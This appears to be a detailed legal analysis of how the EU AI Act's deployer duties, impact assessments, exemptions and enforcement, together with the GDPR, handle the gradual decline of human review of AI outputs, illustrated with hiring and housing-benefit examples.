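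A deployer can reasonably argue for keeping logs for two years, because monitoring is one of the purposes of the logs Article 12 requires, and nobody can monitor a slow change with records that are deleted after six months. A data protection authority could accept this argument and still ask why the deployer needs names and CVs for monitoring.

The deployer can avoid much of the conflict by deleting the detailed logs but keeping monthly totals of decisions and overrides. This works less well in a small team. If one recruiter does all the reviews, the totals are still data about her, and she may object to a lasting record of her performance. Totals also don't let anyone re-examine an old decision. To find out whether recruiters used to catch more of the tool's errors, the chain would have to keep a sample of early applications with the identifying details removed, and those details are difficult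 to remove from CVs.

### Can a log prove that oversight was possible?

Even an intact log may be poor evidence of oversight. In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, a technical report on AI agents, Janssen (2026) argues that a log can satisfy the duty to record events without showing that a human was able to intervene.

A yes-or-no question can be answered from a record only if some procedure gives the correct answer from that record in every case. Suppose two supermarkets have identical log entries, in which the tool ranks an applicant 140th and a rejection goes out four minutes later. At one, a recruiter was free to stop the rejection in that time, while at the other, the recruiter's manager had told her that morning not to overrule the tool. Any procedure for telling from the log whether the recruiter was free to intervene would give the same answer for both supermarkets, so it would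 be wrong about one of them.

Janssen concludes that a record can settle such a question only if it labels events by the relevant legal category and contains the relationship on which the answer depends. To show that a person could intervene, it would have to include who had the authority to do so when the decision was made and how long they had to act. More logging of the same kind adds little without this information.

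Janssen accepts that a bare log may meet part of the Article 12 duty and does not claim that the Act prescribes a format. Janssen's legal argument relies more on Article 14, which requires effective oversight. An organisation cannot cite a log as evidence that such oversight was possible if nobody can tell this from the log. The ICML paper goes further and treats ordinary logs as falling short of Article 12 itself.

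The reasoning is sound but close to true by definition, since a log that omits authority cannot prove it. How much this matters in practice depends on what real logs contain, and Janssen acknowledges that the criterion would be trivial if they already contained these facts. The report describes a planned experiment in which three panels of experts judge the same cases from plain logs, from logs with links between events, or from fully labelled records, but it has no results yet. A deployer can also use other evidence. Sharma considers an organisation chart inadequate and looks instead for a named reviewer, that person's decision authority, what triggers an intervention and how problems are escalated. Documents that record these details, read with timestamps, might establish what the log alone does not. However, they would have to be up to date, and in the second shop the written procedure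 would still give the recruiter authority she had lost.

A richer record of this kind would show that a recruiter could have intervened, but not that she considered doing so. The criterion also applies only to specific events, and Janssen expressly excludes statistical properties of many decisions. A decline in how often overseers intervene is one such property, and detecting it requires a long series of records.

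### A fall too slow for six months of logs

Suppose the supermarket chain's recruiters make 500 decisions a month with the ranking tool, and their override rate falls evenly from 12% to 4% over 24 months, or by one third of a percentage point a month. Suppose also that the logs record every override, the chain deletes each entry after six months, and each decision is independent of the others.

At the end of the second year, the chain has logs for months 19 to 24. To look for a trend, it can compare the first three months with the last three. The average override rate falls from 5.5% to 4.5%, with 1,500 decisions in each half.

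Rates vary by chance from one quarter to the next even when nothing has changed. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation. For the difference between two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, each based on *n* decisions, it is

standard error = √[(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / *n*].

Here that gives √[(0.055 × 0.945 + 0.045 × 0.955) / 1,500], or about 0.8 points. The observed fall of 1 point is only 1.3 standard errors. If the true rate were constant, a difference at least that large in either direction would occur about one time in five, so a sensible manager would make nothing of it. With all 24 months of logs, the chain could instead compare the first quarter of the first year with the last quarter of the second:

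| Logs kept | Months compared | Average override rates | Difference | Standard error | Difference ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last 6 months | 19–21 and 22–24 | 5.5% and 4.5% | 1.0 point | 0.80 points | 1.3 |
| All 24 months | 1–3 and 22–24 | 11.5% and 4.5% | 7.0 points | 0.98 points | 7.1 |

A difference of seven standard errors would occur by chance less than once in a billion times. Both rows compare 3,000 decisions, so the longer record helps only because the two periods are further apart.

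The choice of window hardly matters. The rate also falls by 1 point, with a standard error of 0.99, over six months from the middle of the two years, when it is around 8%. Fitting a trend line through the last six monthly rates gives a slope about 1.4 standard errors from zero, which is only slightly better than comparing halves.

An employer with 50,000 decisions a month would have a standard error of only 0.08 points and would see the fall clearly within six months. But it would see only a fall from 6% to 4%, and would not know that recruiters once overruled the tool three times as often as they do now. A falling override rate can also reflect a better tool, so even with the full 24 months of logs, the chain could conclude only that something had changed and that it should re-check a sample of decisions.

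The 24 pairs of monthly totals would be enough for this comparison and would fit on one page. Article 26(6) does not require a deployer to extract them before deleting the logs.

### Police searches of recorded footage

Police who use facial recognition on recordings have stricter duties under Article 26(10). To search for a particular suspect or convicted person, they need authorisation from a court, or from an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and open to judicial review. They must request it in advance or within 48 hours. They do not need it to make an initial identification of a possible suspect based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. If the authority refuses, the police must stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it. They may never base a decision that harms someone's legal position solely on the system's output.

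The police must document each use in the relevant police file and give that documentation to the market surveillance authority and the national data protection authority on request. They must also send both authorities an annual report on their use of these systems.

An annual report to two outside bodies is a promising way to detect oversight drift, but Article 26(10) requires only that it cover the "use" of the systems. The report need not state how many matches the human reviewers rejected, how many confirmed matches later proved wrong, or how long the reviews took. A police force could report 1,200 authorised and documented searches every year while its reviewers' rejection rate fell from 30% to 3%.

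The reports may also combine several deployments and leave out sensitive operational data. If reviewers in one unit reject 300 of 1,000 matches and those in another reject 10 of 1,000, the combined rejection rate is 15.5%, although the units' own rates are 30% and 1%. The log may not help much either. It must record who verified a match under the two-person check, but where the police are exempt from that check, there may be no one to record.

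The authorities could learn more from the police files by comparing a sample from this year with one from three years ago. If the force had recorded reviewers' reasons and rejections, the authorities could see whether reviewers still gave reasons and still rejected doubtful matches. Member states may also adopt stricter laws on these systems, which could require the annual reports to include rejection rates.

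### A duty to store, not to read

The first of the four questions is whether the duty continues after first use. The duty in Article 26(6) continues for as long as the system generates logs. But the obligation to keep any one entry can end after six months, so the entries from the launch are the first that the supermarket chain may delete. Later reviewers would need those entries as a baseline.

The provider largely determines whether the logs record human actions as well as the system's. Only remote biometric systems must record who verified a result, and if a log omits human overrides, Article 26(6) does not require the deployer to add them.

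Article 26(6) requires a deployer to keep logs for at least six months but sets no date by which it must read them. A deployer that stores every entry for six months without reading any has met this duty. Any obligation to read them would have to come from its separate duty to monitor the system.

Apart from the police reports, outsiders see the logs only if they ask. An inspector who asked the supermarket chain for its logs after two years would receive six months of records, which would show an override rate of around 5% but not that the rate had started at 12%.

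## The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the AI Act requires some deployers to write a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they first use a system and to send the results to the market surveillance authority. The assessment includes a description of how people will oversee the system. An inspector could later compare that description with what staff actually do, even after two years, when the deployer may have deleted every log from its first months of use.

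### Who has to make an assessment

The supermarket chain does not have to assess its ranking tool. The European Commission's *Article 27* text imposes the duty on public bodies and on private entities that provide public services, for nearly every use listed in Annex III. It also covers any deployer that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance. Freshfields explains that the duty excludes systems used as safety components of critical infrastructure, such as road traffic or the water supply. Systems that are high-risk because of product safety law are also exempt.

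A public body has this duty because of its legal status, so a city that bought the supermarket's ranking tool to hire clerks would have to assess it. A private hospital probably would too, because recital 96 of the Act mentions healthcare as a field in which private entities provide public services. A bank's duty depends on what the system does, so it must assess its credit-scoring system but not the tool that ranks its own job applicants.

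*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* (Gill-Pedro, 2025) attributes the focus on public bodies to the position of states as the main bearers of human rights duties. That is a good reason to include a city but a weaker reason to exclude the supermarket, since an applicant wrongly ranked 140th loses the job with either employer.

### What Parliament proposed in 2023

The Commission's original proposal did not require a fundamental rights impact assessment. A&O Shearman's *Zooming in on AI* reports that the European Parliament introduced the requirement in June 2023. Member states contested it in later negotiations, and the final article is narrower than Parliament's version in several ways.

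Gill-Pedro notes that Parliament's version covered all deployers of high-risk systems, including private ones. It required deployers to produce a detailed plan for reducing the harms they had identified, and barred them from using the system if they could not. Larger deployers also had to involve representatives of the people likely to be affected, as far as possible. The final article contains neither requirement. Recital 96 only suggests that deployers could involve affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations.

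Parliament's version was also stricter about later changes, requiring a deployer to conduct a new assessment if it considered during use that the assessment's criteria were no longer met. The final text requires it only to update the information. Both versions leave it to the deployer to notice the change, but a new assessment would have made it examine the risks again, whereas an update can mean correcting one line.

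*Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer organisation CECU, objects to the assessment's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards. It describes the process as a self-assessment by deployers, with few procedural requirements beyond submitting a completed form.

### What the document has to contain

Article 27(1) lists six elements. Suppose a city introduces a tool in January 2028 that screens applications for housing benefit and marks those that look ineligible. Its assessment might contain the following:

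| Required element | What the city might write |
|---|---|
| (a) The processes in which it will use the system | The tool screens each application, and a caseworker reviews the result before the city decides |
| (b) The period and frequency of use | Every working day from January 2028, for about 1,200 applications a month |
| (c) The people and groups likely to be affected | Applicants and their households, especially people with irregular incomes |
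| (d) The specific risks of harm to them | Wrongful refusals, leading to rent arrears or eviction |
| (e) How it will implement human oversight | A trained caseworker spends ten minutes on each application and can overrule the tool |
| (f) The measures to take if the risks materialise | The city suspends the tool, re-examines refusals and pays what it owes, and a named office handles complaints |

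The entry for point (e) is unusually informative. Reviewing 1,200 applications a month at ten minutes each takes 200 hours. If the staffing plan for 2030 leaves only 60 hours a month for this work, an inspector could work out without any logs that the average review cannot last more than three minutes.

Article 27 does not require the city to give such a figure. Point (e) requires only "a description of the implementation of human oversight measures", and links it to the provider's instructions for use. If the instructions say that a qualified person should review the output, the city can probably repeat that sentence and comply. A cautious lawyer might even advise this, because if the city never mentions ten minutes, nobody can later show that it fell short of them.

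Point (f) requires the deployer to describe the measures it will take once harm has begun, including its arrangements for internal governance and complaints. Complaints may reveal weak oversight sooner here than in hiring, because people who know they qualify for a benefit have reason to contest a refusal. But those who cannot face an appeal may fall behind with the rent instead of complaining. Internal governance is more promising, since the city could use it to commit its audit office to re-checking 100 decisions every six months, though again the article does not require this.

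### First use, reuse and updates

Under Article 27(2), the duty to make an assessment "applies to the first use" of the system. After that, the deployer has only a conditional duty to keep the document current.

In "similar cases", a deployer may rely on an existing assessment, whether its own, another deployer's or the provider's, but the article does not define how similar the cases must be. Reuse is sensible for the parts that vary little between places. For example, people with irregular incomes probably face much the same risks from the tool in two neighbouring towns. Reuse makes less sense for the description of oversight, which depends on local staffing. A provider with 200 municipal customers cannot know how many caseworkers each has, and a small town that copies the city's assessment in 2030 could repeat a promise of ten minutes that the city no longer keeps.

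After first use, the deployer must update the assessment if it "considers" that one of the six elements "has changed" or is "no longer up to date". This condition makes the duty weak against gradual decline, because the deployers that most need to update are probably the least likely to realise it. A city that times its reviews will see that they have become shorter and know that its assessment is out of date, but one that has stopped paying attention to its reviews has probably also stopped timing them.

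The suspension duty in Article 26(5) applies when a deployer has "reason to consider" that there may be a risk, which is arguably an objective test. Article 27(2) omits the words "reason to", so a deployer could argue that its duty under that article depends on its actual opinion. Recital 96 uses similar wording and gives an authority little help in rebutting this. The authority's best argument is that the duty would have almost no effect if a public body could avoid it by not checking. EU courts tend to avoid readings that deprive a rule of its effect, but the wording of Article 27(2) makes the deployer's reading harder to avoid.

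### When ten minutes become one

By January 2030, the city's caseworkers spend one minute on each application. The tool still marks 60 eligible applicants as ineligible each month, as it did at the start. In the first months, caseworkers caught 45 of these errors a month, and the city refused 15 people it should have paid. Now caseworkers catch 15, and the city refuses 45.

Three of the six elements are out of date. The description of oversight under point (e) is wrong. The account of the risks under point (d) is also wrong if the city assumed careful reviews, because wrongful refusals have tripled. The description of the process under point (a) is misleading if it presents the caseworker's review as a substantial step.

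The words "no longer up to date" matter here. The city might argue that none of the elements "has changed", since the document still contains the text it wrote in 2028. But a description can become outdated without anyone editing it, so the second condition covers this case even if the first does not. The remaining obstacle is the verb "considers", and its effect depends on how the reviews became shorter:

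| How the reviews became shorter | Does Article 27(2) require an update? |
|---|---|
| The head of the benefits office sets a target of 60 applications an hour | Yes, because the office knows that the description no longer holds |
| The city halves the team without looking at the assessment | Arguably, because it knows of the cut but may not have considered the effect |
| Caseworkers speed up a little each month and nobody measures it | Not on a literal reading, because nobody considers that anything has changed |
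| The same happens, and an auditor then tells the city | Yes, once the city accepts the auditor's finding |
| The assessment promised only that a qualified person would review the output | Probably not under point (e), because a qualified person still does |

The third case, in which caseworkers speed up without anyone noticing, is the purest example of oversight drift, and the update rule is weakest there.

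Even a city that notices the change can comply with little effort. Article 27(2) requires it to "take the necessary steps to update the information", so it can replace "ten minutes" with "one minute". This makes the document accurate but does not help applicants. Alaska Airlines' maintenance manual was likewise accurate each time the airline lengthened the greasing interval.

An honest update would still have some value if the authority received it. The entry "one minute" would suggest that caseworkers lack the support that Article 26(2) requires, and the authority could investigate. The prospect of an investigation also gives the city a reason not to examine its own practice too closely. It is also unclear whether the authority would receive the update. Article 27(3) requires the deployer to notify the authority of the results once it has performed the assessment, but does not mention later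 changes. If updates stay in the city's files, the authority still has the version in which the city promised ten minutes, which is out of date but useful as a record of the original standard.

### The review clause in data protection law

The city probably also has to write a data protection impact assessment. The GDPR requires one when an organisation plans to use personal data in ways likely to create a high risk for people, for example through systematic automated evaluation that leads to significant decisions about them. The assessment must describe the safeguards, which in the city's case would normally include review by a caseworker.

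Article 35(11) of the GDPR then requires the organisation, where necessary, to review "if processing is performed in accordance with the data protection impact assessment", at least when the risk changes. Article 27(2) of the AI Act instead has the deployer update the assessment to match practice. If the assessment specified ten-minute checks but a review found that they took one minute, this would be a departure from the plan under the GDPR but a reason to rewrite the plan under the AI Act.

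The GDPR's trigger is also firmer, because a change in risk does not depend on the organisation's opinion. The GDPR also requires every public authority that handles personal data, except courts acting in their judicial capacity, to appoint a data protection officer, whose tasks include monitoring how the authority carries out these assessments. The city therefore has an officer responsible for checking whether the promised review still takes place, a role that Article 27 does not create.

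The GDPR clause has limits too. The words "where necessary" in Article 35(11) leave the organisation considerable discretion, and the article sets no date either. Someone still has to notice that the risk has changed. The clause also helps only if the data protection assessment describes the caseworkers' review in enough detail for anyone to check it.

### The 2026 changes and the draft template

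The European Union's 2026 amendment rewrote the fourth and fifth paragraphs of Article 27, which deal with paperwork. It left the first three unchanged, so the list of what the assessment must contain, the rule on updating it and the duty to notify are the same as in 2024.

Under the 2024 version, the fundamental rights assessment had to "complement" a data protection assessment that already met some of the same obligations. The new text lets the deployer cross-reference the relevant sections of the data protection assessment or copy parts of them. It also requires the template for the fundamental rights assessment to offer this option where relevant.

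A cross-reference could accidentally help the city. If its description of oversight refers to the promise of ten minutes in the data protection assessment, the GDPR's review clause applies to that promise. But if the city later edits that assessment, the reference will lead to the new wording, and the original figure may be lost unless someone has kept a dated copy. The authority may also receive a reference to a document it does not have.

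A data protection assessment can also miss rights that have little to do with data, such as the rights to housing assistance and to an effective remedy in the housing benefit case. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) calls for clear guidance so that assessments protect all fundamental rights, not only privacy, data protection and non-discrimination. Drawing on interviews with providers, deployers and experts on high-risk AI, FRA (2025) also finds that many of those who develop, sell or use such systems do not know how to assess them systematically. A good questionnaire could help these organisations more than another general principle.

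The Commission published a draft of that questionnaire on 16 November 2026. Its AI Office developed the draft with input from FRA, according to *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The draft's questions follow the structure of Article 27(1), and an explanatory notice covers, among other things, who must make an assessment and when. Deployers will have to use the final version, which the Commission also plans to offer as an online tool. Deployers could volunteer until 4 December to test the draft on one of their own systems, and anyone can comment until 15 January 2027. ENNHRI (2025), the European network of national human rights institutions, had asked for this kind of consultation.

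Article 27(1) brings human oversight into the template through point (e), but it contains no element for a review date. Updating appears only in Article 27(2). The European Commission follows that article's wording and says the duty to update arises when the deployer considers that an element has changed.

The final template could still help considerably to expose drift if it asked deployers how many cases each overseer will handle, how long a review should take, and who will compare these figures with practice, and when. The AI Office cannot create a duty to repeat the assessment by adding a question to a form. But deployers have to submit the completed form, so specific questions would produce specific baselines, and even a deployer that left the review date blank would have had to think about it. The template's legal purpose, which is to help deployers comply "in a simplified manner",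 weighs against such detailed questions.

### Two existing methods

Deployers that want to start before the template is final can use a method from Catalonia's data protection authority, APDCAT. Its model form, the *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* by DPD en xarxa, combines the data protection and fundamental rights impact assessments. Of its 64 pages, about 40 cover data protection and five cover fundamental rights. The fundamental rights part starts with a questionnaire on planning and scope, followed by tables for the probability of harm, people's exposure to it, its gravity and the effort needed to reverse it, and then tables for managing the risks.

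In October 2026 the authority also released free software for the assessment. Rijo (2026), in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*, reports that the software rates four risk indicators for each affected right. If a city repeated the assessment every year and someone measured wrongful refusals, the city could see their probability rise as its reviews became shorter.

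However, the form is mainly a planning document. One of its first questions is which phase of its life cycle the AI system is in. The options run from research through design, training and validation to deployment, so a city in its third year of using a system would tick the same box as one in its first week.

A Commission note of May 2026 offers a related method for researchers who apply for EU funding. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) presents the method as aligned with the AI Act but states that the note is not official EU guidance. Mantelero had already worked on a model for Article 27 in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024).

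*Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the note uses four levels of likelihood and severity for each right, without numerical scores or averages across rights. Avoiding averages is sound, because a low risk to privacy could otherwise offset a high risk that people lose their housing benefit. But four levels are too coarse to register slow change. If reviews shorten from ten minutes to eight, and later to six, an assessor may well leave the likelihood of harm at the same level each time.

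The note includes one questionnaire for researchers and another for the ethics reviewers who examine their projects. Article 27 has no equivalent of the reviewers' questionnaire. A deployer must send its results to the market surveillance authority, but it does not have to wait for an answer before it starts using the system.

### Could a city or a state go further?

A city can choose to repeat its assessment every January. A member state might not be able to require all its public bodies to do so, because national rules that add to an EU regulation may conflict with it.

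Gill-Pedro argues that Article 27 is a minimum standard. On this view, the Act fully harmonises providers' duties so that they can sell the same product across the EU, but leaves member states and their public authorities free to assess systems more thoroughly than Article 27 requires, or not to use them at all. The argument relies on an analogy with a 1993 judgment on the free movement of goods, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that national rules on how shops sell goods, unlike rules on what the goods must be like, generally do not count as barriers to trade. Gill-Pedro compares a public authority's decision on whether to use an AI system, and what checks to make first, to a rule on how shops sell goods. On this reasoning, a provider that loses a sale because a city's assessment was strict could not challenge the decision under internal market law.

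The argument is fairly strong for public bodies, which have always been free not to buy a product. It is less certain for a state that wants private banks to repeat their assessments, because the argument focuses on public authorities and their responsibility for human rights. It also deals mainly with checks before deployment, while a response to drift would need checks years afterwards. Courts have not tested the argument, because Article 27 applies only from December 2027.

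### A plan on file

Article 27 does poorly on the first of the four questions, whether the duty continues after first use. The deployer carries out the assessment at the start and has to update it only if they believe something has changed.

The assessment does better at covering people as well as the system. Point (e) of Article 27 concerns the overseers' work, and a good answer to it can state how many people will review how many cases and for how long. Employers tend not to write these figures down. However, the figures record what the deployer intends, and Article 27 does not require it to measure what its staff then do.

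No date or outside event forces a new check unless the deployer's own governance arrangements or national law provide for one. The GDPR's review clause may prompt the city to look again when the risk changes, but it does not set a date either.

This duty gives outsiders more information than most of the others do. The market surveillance authority receives the results of the assessment. Public authorities must also register their use of most high-risk systems in an EU database, with a summary of the assessment's findings, and keep the entry up to date. Both records describe planned use rather than actual practice, and a summary can easily leave out how long a review should take. The market surveillance authority has no duty to return to the assessment, although an inspector who took the 2028 assessment to the benefits office in 2030 could discover within a morning that reviews had shrunk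 from ten minutes to one. Article 27 is also missing from the Act's list of deployer duties whose breach carries a fine.

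## Which systems escape the duties, and who checks the others

An employer can use AI to sort job applicants for years without owing any of the duties in Article 26 if the tool reaches the market before the high-risk rules start to apply, or if the provider classes the tool's role as too minor to be high-risk. Both exemptions depend on what the provider sold, but oversight drift happens later, among the people who use the tool.

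### Systems already on the market

Article 111(2), as amended in July 2026, exempts operators, including deployers, of high-risk systems that were on the market or in service before the rules start to apply. For Annex III systems, the cut-off is 2 December 2027. The Act covers these operators only if the system's design changes significantly on or after that date. The exemption has no end date for private companies, but providers and deployers of systems "intended to be used by public authorities" must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

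Employers should check the cut-off in the amendment itself, because the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) still give the earlier date of 2 August 2026. That date would wrongly suggest that the Act covers a tool first sold in 2027.

Recital 39 of the amendment extends the exemption to later copies. If a provider lawfully sold at least one unit of a "type and model" before the cut-off, it can keep selling that model without additional obligations as long as the design stays the same. This suits a machine with a model number better than browser-based software that the provider updates every two weeks. The recital does not explain when a new version becomes a new model.

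Recital 177 of the 2024 Act gives some help with "significant change". It treats the term as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification, which includes an unplanned change of purpose. Suppose a provider first sells its ranking tool in March 2027:

| Situation | Do the deployer duties apply? |
|---|---|
| The supermarket chain buys the tool in March 2027 and later halves its review team | No, because the design is the same |
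| Another private employer buys the same unchanged model in 2031 | No, because the provider sold the first copy before the cut-off |
| The provider fixes a security flaw in 2029 | Probably not |
| The provider adds scoring of video interviews in 2029 | Probably, from then on |
| The chain extends the tool to warehouse jobs that the provider did not intend it for | Unclear, because the purpose changes but the design does not |
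| A city uses the tool to hire clerks | Yes, by 2 August 2030, if the provider intended it for public authorities |
| An employer buys a different tool, first sold in January 2028 | Yes |

The city's deadline depends on which users the provider intended the system for. Many ranking tools are offered to any employer, public or private. On a literal reading of the rule, a private chain using such a tool would also have to comply by 2030, though the legislators probably meant only public deployments.

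In the chain's first year with the tool, two recruiters spend ten minutes on each application and catch 60 of the tool's 80 errors per 1,000 applicants. By 2031, one recruiter spends a minute on each and catches 20. The software has not changed since 2027, so the chain still has no duty under Article 26 to assign competent overseers, monitor the tool, keep logs or tell applicants about it. A rival that bought a tool first sold in 2028 and let its reviews shrink in the same way would expose applicants to the same risk, but it would probably breach Article 26(2) because its overseer lacks the necessary support.

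The exemption spares providers from redesigning products they built before the rules and standards existed. That is a fair reason to free providers from design requirements but a weaker one to free deployers from their duties, since giving a trained recruiter enough time requires no change to the software. Some deployer duties rely on documents that an exempt provider never had to write, such as the instructions for use, but the duty to assign competent and supported overseers could have applied without them.

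The exemption also gives providers a reason not to change old tools. For example, a provider might want to add a step in which recruiters enter their own judgement before they see the ranking. If that change counted as significant, it would bring the provider and its customers under the Act.

It is unclear whether exempt operators must still support AI literacy. Article 111(2) exempts them from "this Regulation" except for the banned practices in Article 5, so a literal reading would also release them from the literacy duty in Article 4. But recital 39 mentions freedom from "additional" obligations, and the literacy duty has applied since 2025, so the better reading is that it continues. Data protection and equal-treatment law apply to the chain however old its software is.

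### A tool that prepares the decision

Under Article 6(3), an Annex III system is not high-risk if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work that a person has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing the human assessment, or does preparatory work for an assessment. These exemptions do not apply if the system profiles people.

The European Commission's draft interprets the conditions narrowly. A system that gives a decision-maker general background information may be preparatory, but one that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case is not. Data Protection Report (2026), a legal blog, notes that the draft exempts CV parsers, which copy details from each CV into a standard form, but not ranking tools. The Commission consulted on the draft until 23 July 2026, ahead of formal adoption, according to its *Guidelines on the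 classification of high-risk AI systems* page.

The provider decides for itself whether its system qualifies for the exemption. If it decides that the system does, it must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. After that, neither the provider nor any deployer has the high-risk duties for that system, so no deployer has to assign someone to oversee it.

Suppose the supermarket chain buys a parser instead of a ranking tool. For each applicant, the parser fills in a row with qualifications, languages and years of retail experience. In the first year the recruiters read every CV and use the table as an index. In the second year they read the table and open a CV only when something puzzles them. By the third year they sort the table by experience and reject everyone with less than two years. The parser leaves the experience column blank for 50 of every 1,000 applicants,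 mostly those whose CVs have an unusual layout, and sorting puts blanks at the bottom. Recruiters used to look at the CV when they noticed a blank, but now they reject these applicants along with those who have too little experience.

According to the draft, whether a task is preparatory depends on its role in decision-making and how close it is to the final human decision. By that standard, the parser looks high-risk in its third year. However, the provider applies the standard before it sells the tool, based on the use it intends. Under Article 80, an authority can review the classification and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules, but this provider classified its parser correctly. The authority would have a better case if the provider's brochure had advertised automatic rejection of weak applicants, because sales material helps define the intended purpose.

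Judging the tool before sale is reasonable, because a provider with 200 customers cannot see how each of them uses its parser, and if classification followed actual use, the same product could be high-risk in one company and exempt in another. But this only justifies leaving the provider's classification alone, and the Act could still have required deployers to review, every year or two, how their staff use an exempt tool. The Commission's draft only encourages deployers to check in the EU database that the provider has claimed the exemption. The 2026 amendment made the database less useful for this check by removing the provider's summary of its reasons from the entry.

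Article 6(3) also affects employers that want to use AI to detect drift in human oversight. The draft treats as exempt a system that analyses officials' completed eligibility checks for unusual patterns, provided it does not evaluate individual staff performance. A system that assesses recruiters' personal characteristics while looking for deviations profiles them and is high-risk. An employer could therefore use an exempt tool to learn that its team has begun to accept nearly every ranking, but probably not to identify which recruiter has stopped checking the rankings.

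### How strongly people rely on a score

Data protection law takes more account of what people do with an output. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right has exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice applied this article to SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring agency (case C-634/21). A bank had refused a loan to an applicant with a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost every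 case. The Court of Justice was also concerned that, if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could demand an explanation only from the bank, which did not know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score.

SCHUFA's argument resembles the reasoning behind the preparatory exemption, and the Court rejected it because of how the recipient of the score behaved. This approach can take account of gradual changes in how people use a tool. If the supermarket's recruiters depart from the tool's ranking in 12% of cases one year and in 1% three years later, the AI Act classifies the tool identically in both years. Under the *SCHUFA* approach, the later practice is much more likely to count as automated decision-making, even if the tool has become more accurate, because the Court asked how far the outcome depends on the score.

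The Court did not specify how strong the reliance must be, and the case concerned a settled practice at banks, not one that had changed over time. The Court ruled on a score that predicts a person's behaviour, so it is unclear whether its reasoning covers a blank cell in a parser's table. The judgment also does not require anyone to measure reliance. An applicant who wants to invoke Article 22 has to find out that the recruiters have stopped exercising their own judgement, and the company has little reason to collect the evidence.

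### When a deployer becomes a provider

Under Article 25(1) of the AI Act, a deployer is treated as the provider if it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of an exempt or other non-high-risk system so that it becomes high-risk. The deployer then has the provider's duties as well as its own, including technical documentation and a conformity assessment.

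The clearest example of a change of purpose is an employer using a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants. Data Protection Report gives the related example of building an agent to sift CVs, and advises companies to adopt policies and technical controls so that staff do not accidentally make the company a provider. Whether the employer becomes a provider also depends on how the chatbot's provider presents it. Under the European Commission's draft, a tool that its provider markets for almost any use, without consistently excluding high-risk ones, may already be high-risk when it is sold. The employer would then be an ordinary deployer.

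Article 25 is harder to apply to the parser. If a manager instructs recruiters to reject everyone with less than two years in the experience column, the chain has decided to filter applicants with the parser, and an authority could reasonably call that a new purpose. If recruiters fall into the same habit one by one, the chain has made no such decision. The word "modify" suggests a deliberate change, and the Act defines intended purpose as the use that the provider specifies. Gradual reliance therefore probably falls outside Article 25, at least until managers learn of the practice and let it continue.

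A chain that became the provider would need to know how the parser works. The 2026 amendment requires the original provider to share technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and to give access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. Providers can easily add such a clause to their standard terms, and the chain would then have a provider's duties without the documents it needs to meet them.

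### Who supervises the deployer

National market surveillance authorities enforce the deployer duties for systems that fall under the high-risk rules. EU market surveillance law, which the AI Act extends to deployers, lets these authorities demand documents, open investigations on their own initiative, carry out unannounced inspections and order a company to end a breach. An inspector could therefore visit the supermarket chain's recruitment office without waiting for an incident report and time how long the recruiters spend on each application.

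Member states had to designate these authorities and adopt laws on penalties by 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Many missed the deadline. About a year later, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* listed only five countries that had notified the Commission of a single point of contact (Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania) and three more whose notifications awaited a final national decision (Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain). A country that had not notified the Commission may still have inspectors, and others may have caught up since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that civil society groups were urging EU leaders in November 2026 to support full enforcement.

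Authorities also lack settled benchmarks. The European Parliament's research service found in October 2026 that the standards bodies had published one harmonised standard for the high-risk rules, on providers' quality management, and were still developing the rest. An inspector who finds that a human review took one minute has no agreed figure to compare it with.

The 2026 amendment divides supervision for some systems. The AI Office, the Commission department that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, now has sole responsibility for supervising many systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. It supervises the deployers of these systems only if they are the provider or belong to the provider's group. If a large AI company sells the supermarket chain a ranking tool built on its own model, the AI Office supervises the AI company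 and the national authority supervises the chain. Finding out whether a falling override rate reflects a better tool or less careful recruiters requires evidence from both companies.

A national authority with good reason to suspect a breach can ask the AI Office to investigate, and the AI Office must reply within four months on whether it will act. Incident reports may go to an authority in another country, because the provider sends them to the AI Office, which must pass the information to the authority in the provider's country. If the chain is in Portugal and the provider has its EU representative in Ireland, the report goes to the Irish authority, and the Portuguese authority would have to rely on the chain's own report.

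The AI Office can also order a company to retain all the data and documents the Office needs for an assessment. Such an order would help against drift by stopping the routine deletion of logs after six months, but it would preserve only the logs that still exist when it arrives. The amendment grants this power "in addition to" those of a market surveillance authority, which suggests that the Act gives national authorities no such power.

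### Fines and guidelines

Under Article 99(4), breaching any of the deployer duties in Article 26, from assigning competent overseers to keeping logs, can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A supermarket chain with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts. Since July 2026 this has also applied to "small mid-caps", which the Future of Privacy Forum describes as companies with fewer than 750 employees and a turnover of at most €150 million, so a chain with 600 employees and a turnover of €100 million could be fined at most €3 million.

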